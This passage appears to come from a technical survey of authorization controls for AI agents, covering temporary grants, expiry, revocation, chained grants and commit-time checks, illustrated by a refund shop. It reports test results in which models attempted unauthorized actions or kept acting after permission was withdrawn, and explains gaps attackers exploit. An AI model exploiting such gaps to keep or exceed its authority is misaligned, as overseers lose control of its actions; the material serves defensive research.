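A helper may need access to an order for twenty seconds but hold that access for a full minute, or for the whole shift if its credential keeps renewing. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase for a temporary permission that stays available after the subtask that justified it has ended. The paper's enforcement point for coding agents, PORTICO, ends such permissions when a particular event occurs.

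In his main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file of a program and carry the change through to a second file. PORTICO handles the permissions in five steps:

1. **Contract.** A written contract lists what the agent may use from the start (the first file and its tests), what it may ask for later (the second file) and what it may never have (the packaging notes, for example). It also lists the events that end a temporary permission.
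2. **Request.** The agent asks for the second file. A request can only select a rule that is already in the contract, so a request for the packaging notes fails no matter what reason the agent gives.
3. **Grant.** PORTICO issues handles for reading and changing the second file. A handle is a reference that works for one task, one resource and one kind of action. It belongs to an epoch, a version number for authority that only goes up. The agent finds the handles among its tools on the next turn.
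4. **Use.** The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. **Closure.** When the tests pass, PORTICO ends the grant and removes the handles from the agent's tools. The agent may still remember the file's name or try an old handle, but PORTICO refuses because the epoch has closed.

The test result counts because PORTICO ran the tests itself. PORTICO ignores an agent's own statement that the subtask is complete. If a permission ended only when the agent reported finishing, the agent could keep it by never reporting. Reopening access requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval. In the shop, a helper's permission to refund order 7731 could end when the order system records the refund, whatever the helper or the customer says about the case.

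To measure the effect of closure alone, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that made the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. Both systems completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused every time and the comparison system always allowed it. In a separate test, scripts tried to write to files through old handles. All six attempts failed under PORTICO and succeeded under the comparison system. The results were the same in six more cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, which covered file changes, version control and network requests.

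These were small tests in purpose-built settings, and the comparison system was bound to allow reuse because it had no way to end a grant. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted write test as a check that the software follows its protocol. The results show that closure works as designed, but they do not measure how often a real agent would misuse a leftover permission. On fourteen tasks in real Python projects, every system he tried finished without a forbidden action, including one that gave the agent full access. His test set-up also handled only one request at a time. If several run at once, the system has to recheck the handle immediately before each change. Otherwise, a call that PORTICO approved before closure can still take effect afterwards.

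Closing permissions early prevented some legitimate work. In another 42 cases on real projects, the agent succeeded in 31 under PORTICO and in all 42 when grants stayed open. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed too soon, contracts with no trusted way to reopen access, and models that didn't request a new grant. He considers an unfinished task the better failure because people can see it, whereas a leftover permission stays hidden. That seems right for a coding project, where a developer can reopen the file, but less so for a customer who waits over a weekend for a refund.

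An event may also never occur. If a helper hangs before it issues the refund, the order system never records one and the permission stays open. PORTICO can close a grant at the end of a phase of work or of the whole run, but the shop would do better to add a time limit. The permission could then end when the order system records the refund or after one minute, whichever comes first.

### How expiry goes wrong

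Expiry depends on clocks, which can be wrong. Gray and Cheriton found that if the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the workstation can go on using a lease after it has expired on the server. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals. With credentials, the dangerous case is a slow clock at the service that checks the expiry time. When Deochake set that clock 30 seconds behind, helpers could continue for 70 seconds after their parent stopped, instead of 40. The same error adds 5% to the life of a ten-minute credential but 50% to that of a one-minute credential, so shorter lifetimes need more accurate clocks. As a partial remedy, Gray and Cheriton mention stating the lease as a duration, so that the two clocks must run at nearly the same speed but don't have to show the same time.

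Renewal often happens without any new decision. A background loop requests a fresh credential every minute, the issuing service grants each valid request, and the agent stays authorised for as long as its process runs. A heartbeat has the same weakness, because it shows only that the parent agent is running, not that it is behaving well. A parent agent that is following an attacker's instructions will keep signing heartbeats for its helpers. In Deochake's test of a stolen helper key, the thief and the real helper could both log in while the parent was running, and both lost access 13.2 seconds after it stopped.

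At each renewal, the issuing service should therefore check conditions that could lead it to refuse. For the refund agent, it could confirm that the manager's grant still stands, that the shift hasn't ended and that the budget hasn't run out. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design that keeps an agent's keys in secure hardware, adds two technical checks. It ends a credential if the agent's software fails a repeated integrity check or if the linked record of the agent's actions has a break in it. An agent that pays false claims could still pass both checks.

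OAuth services commonly issue a short-lived access token together with a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. If the access token lasts a minute and the refresh token lasts thirty days, anyone who steals the refresh token may have access for thirty days. Every exchange goes through the issuing server, which can refuse it. But the access token's short lifetime protects the shop only if the server rechecks the grant at each exchange and the agent can't read or pass on the refresh token. The refresh token should also expire when the shift ends, so that renewals can't extend access beyond what the manager approved.

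A credential can also expire halfway through a change. Suppose a helper has sent an $80 refund and its credential expires before it can close the complaint. The complaint stays open, and the next agent to pick it up may pay again. The shop can guard against this by requiring the helper to renew its credential before starting any refund it might not finish in time. It can also give the helper a second, longer-lasting permission that only allows it to record what happened. Extending the payment credential for any task in progress would be a mistake, because a compromised helper could always claim to be in the middle of a task.

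Work started with a credential can continue after the credential expires. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that an agent may have used a token to create another token, start a lasting job, or prepare an operation that later goes through without another check of the token. Refunds waiting in the shop's queue can still go out after the credential expires, just as they can after a grant is withdrawn. The $600 limit for a one-minute credential therefore holds only if the enforcement point checks the credential, or the grant behind it, as each payment leaves the queue.

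## Withdrawing permission before it expires

Suppose the support manager learns an hour into the shift that the refund agents are paying false claims. The lease has three hours left, so she revokes the grant, ending it before it expires. Her order changes a record in the shop's systems, but payments stop only when the enforcement point or the payment provider acts on that change.

### How a service finds out

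The simplest method is to ask the issuer before every action whether the permission is still valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the standard way to do this. A service that receives a token sends it to the server that issued it, which replies whether the token is active. Before confirming that a token is active, the server has to check everything that applies, including whether anyone has revoked it. If the server lacks the information to decide, it should reply that the token is not active, so the standard fails closed on that point.

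The service may store an answer and reuse it, but a revoked token then keeps working until the stored answer expires. Richer lets the designer choose the storage time, up to the token's expiry, and notes that highly sensitive systems can choose not to store answers. At six refunds a minute under one grant, storing each answer for 30 seconds would mean sending a query for roughly one refund in four. That saves four or five queries a minute but can let through three extra refunds, totaling $300, after the token is revoked, which is another reason for the shop to check every payment.

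*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), a second OAuth standard, defines how an application tells the issuing server that it no longer needs a particular token. The server accepts this message only from the application that received the token, so the refund agent's software could revoke its own token, but the manager would need another way to cancel it. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2024), a draft, proposes a broader message that a security tool or a company's login service can send to request that all of one user's tokens be revoked.

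Under the 2013 standard, revoking a refresh token should also end the access tokens that came from the same grant. But when an application revokes an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can then use it to fetch a new access token. The server also sends the same success reply for a token it doesn't recognise, so an attempt to revoke a mistyped token appears to succeed. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the application has to assume that the token still exists and try again later.

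The revocation request goes to the token's issuer, which may not be the service that accepts the token. Many access tokens are self-contained: they carry their own limits, expiry time and signature, so a service can check them without contacting anyone. News of the revocation won't reach such a service unless it has a separate link to the issuer. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short token lifetimes as an alternative.

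An issuer can also publish a signed list of everything it has revoked, which services download at intervals. Certificate authorities have long published such lists for web certificates, but browsers have often accepted certificates they couldn't check. A service that downloads the list every ten minutes can be ten minutes behind, and the refund agents can spend their whole budget in a third of that time. An attacker who controls the connection might also supply an old list. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a design for withdrawing authority from groups of agents, links each version of its revocation log to the one before. A service that has received a newer version can then reject an older one, but it can't detect an update that never reached it.

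### Pushing the news

The issuer can instead message every affected service as soon as something changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final standards for such messages in September 2025. One, the Shared Signals Framework, governs how systems exchange the messages. Another, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines events such as the end of a login session and applies to "human or robotic users" (OpenID Foundation, *OpenID CAEP 1.0*).

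Microsoft was using the approach well before that. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the general release of Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, to January 2022. Services such as Exchange Online and Teams subscribe to important events from Microsoft's login service. For example, when an administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens, the subscribed service is notified and, as Microsoft explains, answers the user's next request by telling the application to get a new token. The application must be able to understand that reply. When it asks for a new token, the login service can refuse to issue one.

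Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* sets a goal of near-real-time response but warns that events can take up to 15 minutes to spread. Rules about network location take effect instantly. According to Microsoft, without these events its Azure DevOps service could take up to an hour to detect a deleted account, because the existing token had to expire first. A 15-minute delay is a large improvement for an employee's mailbox but would be too slow for the refund agents.

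Microsoft pairs faster revocation with longer-lived tokens. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that tokens can last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60–90 minutes. Microsoft argues in its documentation that this makes applications more stable without weakening security, because events now trigger revocation. That argument depends on the events arriving. If the refund agents had a 28-hour token and the revocation message never reached the provider, the token could outlast seven shifts, each with a fresh $2,000 budget.

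| Method | Delay after the order | Load | If a message is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | time to update the issuer's servers | one query per action | the service gets no answer and knows it |
| Ask and store the answer | the same, plus the storage time | fewer queries | the same, once the stored answer runs out |
| Revoke a named token | depends on how services check tokens | one message per token | the sender gets no confirmation and has to retry |
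| Download a list | up to the time between downloads | one download per service per interval | the service can see that its list is old |
| Push an event | usually short, but up to 15 minutes at Microsoft | one message per event and service | the service may notice nothing and accept the token until it expires |

Pushing suits a service with many requests and few revocations, but the receiver can't tell a broken connection from a period with no revocations. The standards offer some protection. Slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, describe delivery with acknowledgement, which lets the sender notice a message that didn't arrive. The OpenID Foundation's *caep-interop* (2024), a draft profile for compatible products, also lets a receiver request a test event to check that the connection works. The shop could request one every few seconds and stop payments when none arrives.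 A short credential lifetime still limits the loss if a revocation doesn't arrive and these checks miss the failure.

### What makes up the delay

Revocation delay is the time from the order to withdraw a grant until the last action under that grant can take effect. For the refund agents, it might consist of three parts:

1. **Propagation, 5 seconds.** The order has to reach every server that answers questions about the grant. Until it does, some servers know about the revocation and others don't.
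2. **Cached answers, 30 seconds.** The enforcement point may have asked one of the slower servers just before the news got there. It then keeps the answer "active" for another half a minute.
3. **Requests in flight, 10 seconds.** A payment that passed the check at the last moment still has to reach the payment provider.

In the worst case, these add up to 45 seconds. At one refund every ten seconds, the agents pay four or five more refunds, worth up to $500. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for

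v × (TTL + δ)

operations, where v is the rate of operations, TTL is how long a service may rely on an old answer and δ is the propagation delay. With the shop's figures, that comes to 3.5 refunds. The estimate is lower because it leaves out requests in flight. If the shop stopped storing answers, the delay would fall to 15 seconds, or one or two refunds. None of these figures covers refunds still waiting in the job queue.

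As with expiring credentials, the time it takes to notice the misuse and decide to act adds to the revocation delay. If the agents pay false claims at full speed for 20 minutes before anyone notices, the budget is gone before the manager gives the order, and revoking the grant protects only the next shift's budget. If an alarm went off after two minutes and the manager gave the order immediately, the agents would pay sixteen or seventeen refunds, including those during the revocation delay, and the shop would keep at least $300.

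### Withdrawing one grant in a chain

When the manager withdraws the refund agent's grant, every grant that depends on it should end too. But a helper may also hold a grant from somebody else. Suppose the shop has these five grants:

- support manager → refund agent
- refund agent → helper A
- refund agent → helper B
- returns manager → helper B
- helper A → a courier's agent, which belongs to another company and books parcel collections

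The table compares the correct result with the results of two simple procedures. One ends the authority of everybody below the withdrawn grant. The other does the same, but only within the shop's own systems.

| Withdrawn | Who should lose authority | Cut everybody below | Cut only inside the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| support manager → refund agent | refund agent, helper A, courier's agent | these three and helper B | refund agent, helper A, helper B |
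| refund agent → helper B | nobody | helper B | helper B |
| both grants to helper B | helper B | helper B | helper B |

Withdrawing permission from every agent below stops helper B's legitimate work for the returns manager. Withdrawing it only within the company also stops that work, and leaves the courier's agent with authority whose source has been withdrawn.

VERA, the design by Liu and colleagues, gives a rule for the correct result. The agents who should lose authority when somebody withdraws a grant e are

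reach(G) − reach(G − e)

Here G is the full set of grants, and reach(G) is everyone who can trace a chain of grants back to a trusted starting point, such as one of the two managers. When e is removed, everyone who can no longer trace such a chain loses their authority. Helper B keeps its authority in the first two rows because its chain to the returns manager is intact.

Programmers can easily get the third row wrong. Withdrawing either of helper B's grants alone affects no agents, so a system that works out the two withdrawals separately and combines the results leaves helper B running. The system has to remove both grants before tracing the chains. Liu and colleagues tested almost 40,000 groups of withdrawals on random networks, and the separate calculation missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. They treat this as a test of correctness, not an estimate of how often the error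 happens in practice. It could happen during an incident, when a company withdraws many grants at once.

VERA also lets another company check whether an agent still has authority without asking a central server. Each company signs the grants its agents make, and each agent's company signs a complete list of the grants that agent has accepted. A single intact chain of grants shows that an agent still has authority, and the signed list shows when no valid grant remains. If a company tried to cut off a rival's agent by hiding one of the agent's grants, it would be caught because the lists wouldn't match.

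In their main test, Liu and colleagues used LangGraph to run 25 combinations of workflow and input twenty times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had grants from several sources. Across 1,960 single withdrawals, revoking authority from every agent below gave the correct result in 35.7% of cases, and revoking it only within one company did so in 49.0%. In 320 withdrawals where the agent had another valid source of authority, revoking from every agent below stopped the agent every time, while VERA kept it running every time.

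VERA's perfect score was guaranteed because its own rule defines the correct result. The failure rates of the simpler procedures are more informative, but they come from workflows the team wrote. In 18 loop-free workflows from public projects by other people, cutting off everyone below gave the wrong result for 54.9% of the connections. These were connections in program code, and nobody had tried to revoke them. In a network of 2,000 agents, finding who should lose authority took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took nearly half a second. The check happens when the revocation arrives, so it doesn't slow down individual actions.

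The rule assumes that any one valid grant is enough. If the shop required both managers to authorise helper B, withdrawing either grant should stop it, and VERA would need a different rule. Liu and colleagues also leave it to other systems to deliver revocations, so a service that hasn't received one can still make the wrong decision.

A helper that keeps working after losing one grant should do only what its remaining grant allows. Zhu and Wang warn that a shared agent could otherwise finish one principal's withdrawn work under another's authority. They require a recorded, single-step switch to a grant that is sufficient on its own. Helper B could therefore keep working on damaged returns, but it could not finish a late-delivery complaint from the refund agent unless the returns manager's grant also covered it.

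### What the system has to remember

A list of current permissions doesn't contain enough information to apply this rule. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why with two histories that look the same until somebody withdraws a grant. In the shop, the first history might be that the manager authorised the refund agent, which then authorised helper A. In the second, the manager also authorised helper A directly. The same agents can act in both histories, and each agent's authority traces back to the same people. But if the manager withdraws the refund agent's grant, helper A must stop in the first history and may continue in the second.

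Choi and colleagues calculate how much a system has to remember. Take a chain in which a manager authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and so on up to agent N. Anyone in the chain could also have made a direct grant to someone two or more steps below. There are N(N − 1)/2 such possible grants, and none changes who can act today. Each may exist or not, which gives

2^(N(N − 1)/2)

histories that look identical now and can require different decisions later. For the refund agent and two helpers, that is eight. For 1,000 agents, the system needs at least 499,500 yes-or-no facts, or about 62 kilobytes. A database can store that easily. A company could reduce the amount by allowing each agent only one source of authority, but then helper B couldn't have kept working.

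Language models had trouble keeping these records even when there was enough room. Choi and colleagues gave two open models, Qwen and Gemma, a memory of 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The models updated it eight times, once after every eight events, and then had to decide whether an action was still permitted after a further withdrawal. Each test was a pair of cases with opposite correct answers, and a model scored only if it got both right. With their own memories, Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma 61. With exact records, which would have fitted in the same space, Qwen solved 94 and Gemma 88. A correct memory didn't guarantee a correct answer. In one group of tests, 30 pairs of Gemma's memories passed every check, but it answered only 15 of those pairs correctly.

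In a separate test, GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solved 30 of 32 pairs with the full history and none with a short extract. The extract was identical for both cases in each pair, so no model could have solved them from it. The failure is therefore not evidence of a weakness in GPT-5.6, but it is relevant to any company that gives an agent a summary of its permissions. Four other models scored 0 to 2 out of 16 with extracts, and 15 or 16 once a trusted service also supplied the decision.

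The last test compared an advisory check with an enforced one. In 128 cases with each method, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions. All eight took effect when the check was only advisory, while an enforcement point that consulted the exact records blocked them all. Blocking the actions didn't improve Qwen's judgement, and Qwen solved no pairs with either method. The result follows from how an enforcement point works, and the researchers didn't test one with outdated records. Still, it supports keeping the records in the decision service, where a model's mistake can't change them.

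### The Salesloft Drift tokens

A theft in August 2025 shows how mass revocation works in practice. Drift, a chat product from the software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected it to its customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Somebody stole those tokens. Google Threat Intelligence Group's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), and later updates to it give these dates:

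- **8–18 August:** The attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts.
- **9 August:** They used other Drift tokens to read e-mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
- **20 August:** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift's connection to Salesforce.
- **28 August:** Google's investigators confirmed the theft of the e-mail tokens. Google revoked them and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace.

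Twelve days passed between the first known export and the revocation. A fifteen-minute delay in spreading the revocation would have added less than 0.1% to that time. Revoking every token also disconnected companies whose data the attackers had never touched. That was reasonable when nobody knew which tokens were safe, but revoking tokens selectively requires good records from before the incident. The first revocation covered only one of Drift's connections, and the investigators later advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

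The attackers searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other services. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, reported in September 2025 that it had found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text of support cases. It replaced all of them and found no sign of misuse. Revoking Drift's tokens could not have disabled Cloudflare's tokens, because a different company had issued them.

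### What revocation cannot reach

Revoking a grant stops its future use but can't recall data that an agent has already read or sent. If the refund agent has copied customers' addresses into a report, the report still contains them after the manager withdraws the agent's access to the order database. Zhou and Zhang note that even an ordinary cached result can outlast an agent's access to its source. The shop has to find and delete such copies separately, and it can't delete those held by outsiders.

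Revoking permission also does not undo what the agents have already done. If they have paid twenty false claims, the shop has to reclaim the money through new transactions, which need their own permission and may fail. A message sent to a customer is even harder to take back.

A copied credential also keeps working wherever a service doesn't check for revocation. Suppose the refund agent once had the payment provider's key, and an attacker copied it. If the manager withdraws the agent's grant, the shop's enforcement point will refuse every request from the agent. But the attacker can send requests straight to the provider, which will accept them because the key is still valid. To stop the attacker, the shop has to get the provider to cancel the key.

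## Checking permission at the moment of action

At 10:00 the support manager approves a $140 refund on order 7731. The refund agent reads her approval, prepares the payment request and puts it in the job queue at 10:01. At 10:02 the manager realises she misread the complaint and withdraws her approval. At 10:03 a background program takes the request from the queue and sends it to the payment provider, and the customer gets the $140 even though the approval has been withdrawn.

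The approval was valid when the agent read it, and the order, amount and card didn't change. Rechecking the order would have found nothing wrong, and the provider would report a successful payment. Benchmarks can also miss actions taken after permission is withdrawn. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, and withdrew permission just before the agent made its first change. Four of the five models tested made the change in all twelve of their runs. They had no access to information about the withdrawal, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

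Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. In the classic version, a program checks that a user may open a file, and someone swaps the file before the program opens it. Agents widen the gap between check and use because a language model takes time to read one result and choose the next step. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study the fault in agents. They judged that in 56 of 66 multi-step tasks, a later step relied on something that could have changed since an earlier one. When they merged such pairs of steps into single tools, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

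Web pages are harder to handle because an outside program can't freeze a page while deciding what to do, so the page may change before the program acts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, found this fault across ten open-source browser agents. An agent might read an acceptable price, then click "confirm" after the page has raised it. Their fix is to check the page again immediately before the click, which cuts the gap between check and click from seconds to about a tenth of a second. That is enough for most accidental changes, but a hostile site can time a change to fall within the gap. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on the problem.

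### Commit-time authorization

The commit point is the last moment at which a system can still prevent an effect. For the $140 refund, it comes at 10:03, just before the background program hands the request to the provider. Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule for that moment, which he calls commit-time authorization. It requires at least one complete, current justification to cover the exact effect. A justification has five parts.

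| Part | For the $140 refund | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant (g) | the manager's approval names this payment and still stands | she withdrew it at 10:02 |
| Current facts (P) | the order record is at the version she approved | the customer has since changed the complaint |
| Completed dependencies (O) | the fraud check has finished | the check is still running |
| Exact match (b) | the request pays $140 to the card used for order 7731 | the request names another order |
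| Eligible path (e) | the helper handling the case is still assigned to it | the shop has cancelled the helper's job |

In symbols, leaving out the label for the shop's policy, the rule is

CTA(x, C) ≡ ∃J ∈ C : Valid(x, J)

Here C is the set of justifications on offer, and J is one of them. The letter x stands for the current state of all the records together with c, the exact effect. The condition for a valid justification is

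Valid(x, J) ≡ Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

The last five terms are the rows of the table. Shape means the justification contains every part the policy requires. Trusted means each part comes from a source entitled to state it, such as the order database for the order's version. Coherent means all the parts belong to the same justification. A policy can leave out facts, dependencies or the path if they don't matter for a kind of action, but it always requires a grant and an exact match.

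An action needs only one valid justification. If the returns manager had separately approved the same $140 payment, it could go ahead at 10:03 even though the support manager had withdrawn approval.

An agent's permission and the details of its action both need checking immediately before it acts. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested this by changing one or both after an initial check had passed, which made 4,403 proposed actions invalid. A system with no later check necessarily carried out all of them. Rechecking only the action's details let through 61%, and rechecking only the permission let through 39%. Rechecking both together stopped every invalid action and allowed all 5,899 that were still valid. The changes were synthetic, so these results show which faults each check can catch, but not how common those faults are.

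### Evidence from two different approvals

The Coherent condition prevents an error that is easy to program by accident. Santos-Grueiro's example is a support ticket, but a refund works equally well. The manager gives approval 3 for a $140 refund when the order record is at version 7. The customer then adds a photograph, which makes it version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for the new version, then looks at the photograph more closely and withdraws approval 4. Nobody withdraws approval 3, since it applies to an outdated version.

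| | Is the approval live? | Is it for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | yes | no |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | no | yes |

Suppose the enforcement point checks separately for a live approval and for evidence that matches version 8. The first check finds approval 3, and the second finds approval 4. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, so the refund goes out, even though no live approval covers a refund on the order as it now stands.

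Checking the conditions separately is a mistake because it shows only that each condition is met by some justification, while the rule requires one justification that meets them all. COMMITGATE, the software Santos-Grueiro built to apply the rule, has each source sign its statement together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. The software then compares the identifiers and rejects any mix of statements from different justifications. When he removed that comparison in a test, the software let a mixed justification through.

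He found this fault only in cases he constructed, so nobody knows how often it happens in practice. It seems most likely in a system that keeps approvals and order records in different databases and checks each with separate code.

### Making the check and the write one operation

Even a complete check can go out of date before the payment. If the enforcement point approves the refund at 10:02:00 and records the payment a fifth of a second later, the manager can withdraw permission in between. As with the shared budget, the solution is for the database to check permission and record the payment in one indivisible step, called a transaction. The manager's change then takes effect either before the transaction, in which case the check fails, or after the payment has been recorded.

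COMMITGATE's own check is provisional. It gathers the signed statements and selects a complete justification, but the service that makes the change has to check again as part of the change.

One transaction usually can't cover two separate services. Suppose the shop keeps approvals in its support system and payments in a payment system. The payment system can't lock the manager's approval, so Santos-Grueiro uses a single-use reservation to carry the permission across:

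1. COMMITGATE selects a complete justification when the refund reaches the front of the queue.
2. The support system checks that justification and issues a reservation. The reservation names the approval, the policy version, the exact payment and the order's version. It also has an expiry time and a number that works only once.
3. The payment system checks the reservation, marks its number as used and records the payment, all in one transaction.
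4. If anybody presents the reservation again, the payment system refuses it.

Santos-Grueiro compared the reservation method with simpler ones in 300 runs involving two services. Checking that the ticket's version was unchanged stopped none of the writes whose approval had been withdrawn. Rereading both services before the write caught earlier withdrawals but missed later ones. The reservation method stopped the write in both cases. In all these runs, however, the withdrawal came before the approval service had issued a reservation.

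A reservation is a very short lease, and it can remain valid after the approval behind it is withdrawn. If it lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation was issued. With a ten-second reservation issued at 10:01:55, the payment system could still pay at 10:02:04, four seconds after the manager withdrew approval. To prevent this, the shop would need reservations it can cancel or a way for both systems to commit together.

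Shorter reservations reduce the exposure but can expire before use. Santos-Grueiro tested bursts of sixteen simultaneous requests, each for a different record, on cloud machines. About 96% finished within 100 milliseconds, and at least 99.69% within 300. A one-second reservation would therefore be ample for a shop that pays six refunds a minute.

When all sixteen requests were for the same record, only one succeeded, however long the reservations lasted. The first write changed the record's version, and the other fifteen requests specified the old one. The shop should tie each approval to the version of the order it covers, not to the shift's budget record, which changes with every payment.

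### Approvals that name one exact effect

An approval can also fail to cover an action when nothing has changed. Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories (public notices of faults the makers have fixed) from three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In twelve, the product did something outside the approval's scope although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed.

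- **Outside the approval:** Cursor showed the user a command but hid its arguments. Claude Code had approval for a plugin at one fixed version and ran the latest code from a branch of the same name.
- **Outlived a change:** OpenClaw had approval to run a script and ran it after somebody had rewritten the contents. It also carried out a queued action after the policy had become stricter.

Checking whether anything had changed since the approval would have caught none of the twelve. Catching them required comparing what the person approved with what the product was about to do. The seventeen advisories show that such faults reached users, but not how common they are, because thirteen concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro sorted them all himself.

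UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe how to tie an approval to one exact action. The agent first prepares the complete action without executing it. The person then approves a digest of the action, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. The approval also records who gave it, expires after fifteen minutes and contains a single-use number. Just before acting, the program recomputes the digest and checks that the conditions the person relied on still hold. If anything differs, it stops and prepares a new request, because extending the old approval to cover the change would defeat its purpose.

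The single-use number doesn't prevent every duplicate. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one confirmation to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. If the issuer has recorded only that the first token was used, it issues a second one, and another $500 goes out. In 10,152 test runs with uncertain outcomes, agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time, and 58% of the time when the reply had been lost.

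Xu and colleagues therefore record the use under the person's confirmation instead of the token. When a request is repeated, the system finds the existing record and continues under the same identifier, so the receiving service can recognise the repeat. They stopped and restarted programs at awkward moments in 12,000 trials and saw no duplicate effects, as long as the service honoured the identifier. An ordinary record on a central server worked just as well as their special token. Commit-time authorization doesn't use up the original approval by itself, so the shop would have to add this record.

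*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, is stricter and uses up an exact approval even if the tool fails. That is simple and safe, but the agent would have to ask the manager for approval again after a failed refund.

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) found in *AID-Guard* that their strictest setting, which allowed only the exact effects on an approved list, reduced the completion of legitimate tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points. To limit this loss, the shop could require exact approval only for refunds above $100 and let the ordinary grant cover the rest. It would still have to check each request against the grant, but the grant would permit a range of values.

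### LangChain and the added delay

LangChain's standard approval step pauses an agent until a person approves its proposed call, then makes the call without checking the approval or outside records again. Santos-Grueiro ran five models on tasks in which somebody changed a relevant record during that pause. The change happened as planned in 23 of 25 runs. LangChain made all 28 waiting writes, although no current approval covered them. When Santos-Grueiro added a check in matching runs, the system refused all 28.

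The models had no turn between the change and the write, so a more careful model would have done no better. In a separate study, timely notices helped some models, but permission can always be withdrawn after an agent reads its last message. The perfect score is less informative because the enforcement and the scoring applied the same rule. The runs do show that LangChain's own approval step leaves the gap open and that a developer can close it without modifying LangChain.

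All five models also ran into the problem without any outside change. Each sent two writes to the same ticket in one message, both approved for version 7. The first write created version 8, and LangChain then made the second under the old approval. This may be harmless for two corrections to a customer's address, but may not be for two refunds on one order.

The added check also refused some harmless writes. The test policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so the check refused three or four writes per model because of a change in a field the agent had never read. In another test, tying approvals to a service-wide counter blocked all nine harmless cases, while tying them only to the relevant facts blocked none.

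COMMITGATE's initial check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer, comparing average median times, than that of a simpler program that applied the same policy and used the same reservations. This difference measures only the time added by COMMITGATE's way of selecting evidence, so a shop that currently has no final check would see a larger delay. The whole path, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible for a shop that issues one refund every ten seconds.

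### When the payment provider is outside

The shop can't normally include an outside provider in its own database transaction, so Tong and colleagues put the decisive check at the point of submission. The shop's system checks the permission and records the attempt in one transaction, and only then sends the request. If the manager withdraws her approval before that transaction, the payment doesn't go out. A later withdrawal doesn't cancel the request, which may already be on its way.

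In Tong and colleagues' design, if the provider's reply is lost, the $140 stays charged to the budget while the system asks the provider for the result. The system may release the money or make one replacement payment only when it has both proof that the first request did not result in a payment and a block that prevents that request from arriving late. Without the block, the delayed request and its replacement could both result in payments.

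This depends on the provider remembering each request's identifier and result. In tests with Stripe, thirty overlapping attempts to confirm and cancel a payment and ten recoveries from crashes produced no duplicates. If a provider doesn't offer that guarantee, the design leaves an uncertain payment charged and doesn't retry it automatically. The customer may then have to wait for a person to resolve it.

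### Where the guarantee stops

Commit-time authorization protects only against changes in the facts that the policy lists. Three of the seventeen advisories depended on facts, such as a script's contents, that a policy would have to name explicitly. Shu's system made no errors on the changes it was built to track, but it let through 25% of 2,560 attacks from a broader test suite. The suite came from Zheng and Yang's *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for preserving security facts as they pass between separate controls. Many of the successful attacks involved the origin of data or the steps that had transformed it, facts that Shu's list omitted.

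Shu also rebuilt a version of Santos-Grueiro's approach, and it let through 44.5% of the same attacks. Santos-Grueiro objects that the rebuilt version used a different policy and a different receiving service. The objection is reasonable, but it confirms how much the result depends on the policy.

The list of facts to check should include only those that affect whether the action is permitted. An early version of Shu's system required an internal identifier to stay the same, so it refused legitimate actions when another component regenerated that identifier without changing anyone's permission. For a refund, the list should include the order's amount and delivery status, but not when somebody last opened the record.

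The guarantee also requires a service that can check permission and write in one operation, and every protected effect has to pass through that service. Many websites and older systems offer no such operation. With those, the shop can shorten the gap between the check and the write, as Jiang and colleagues do, but can't close it. A payment sent straight to the provider with a copied key avoids the check entirely, and parallel work can too if an approval gate doesn't hold it back.

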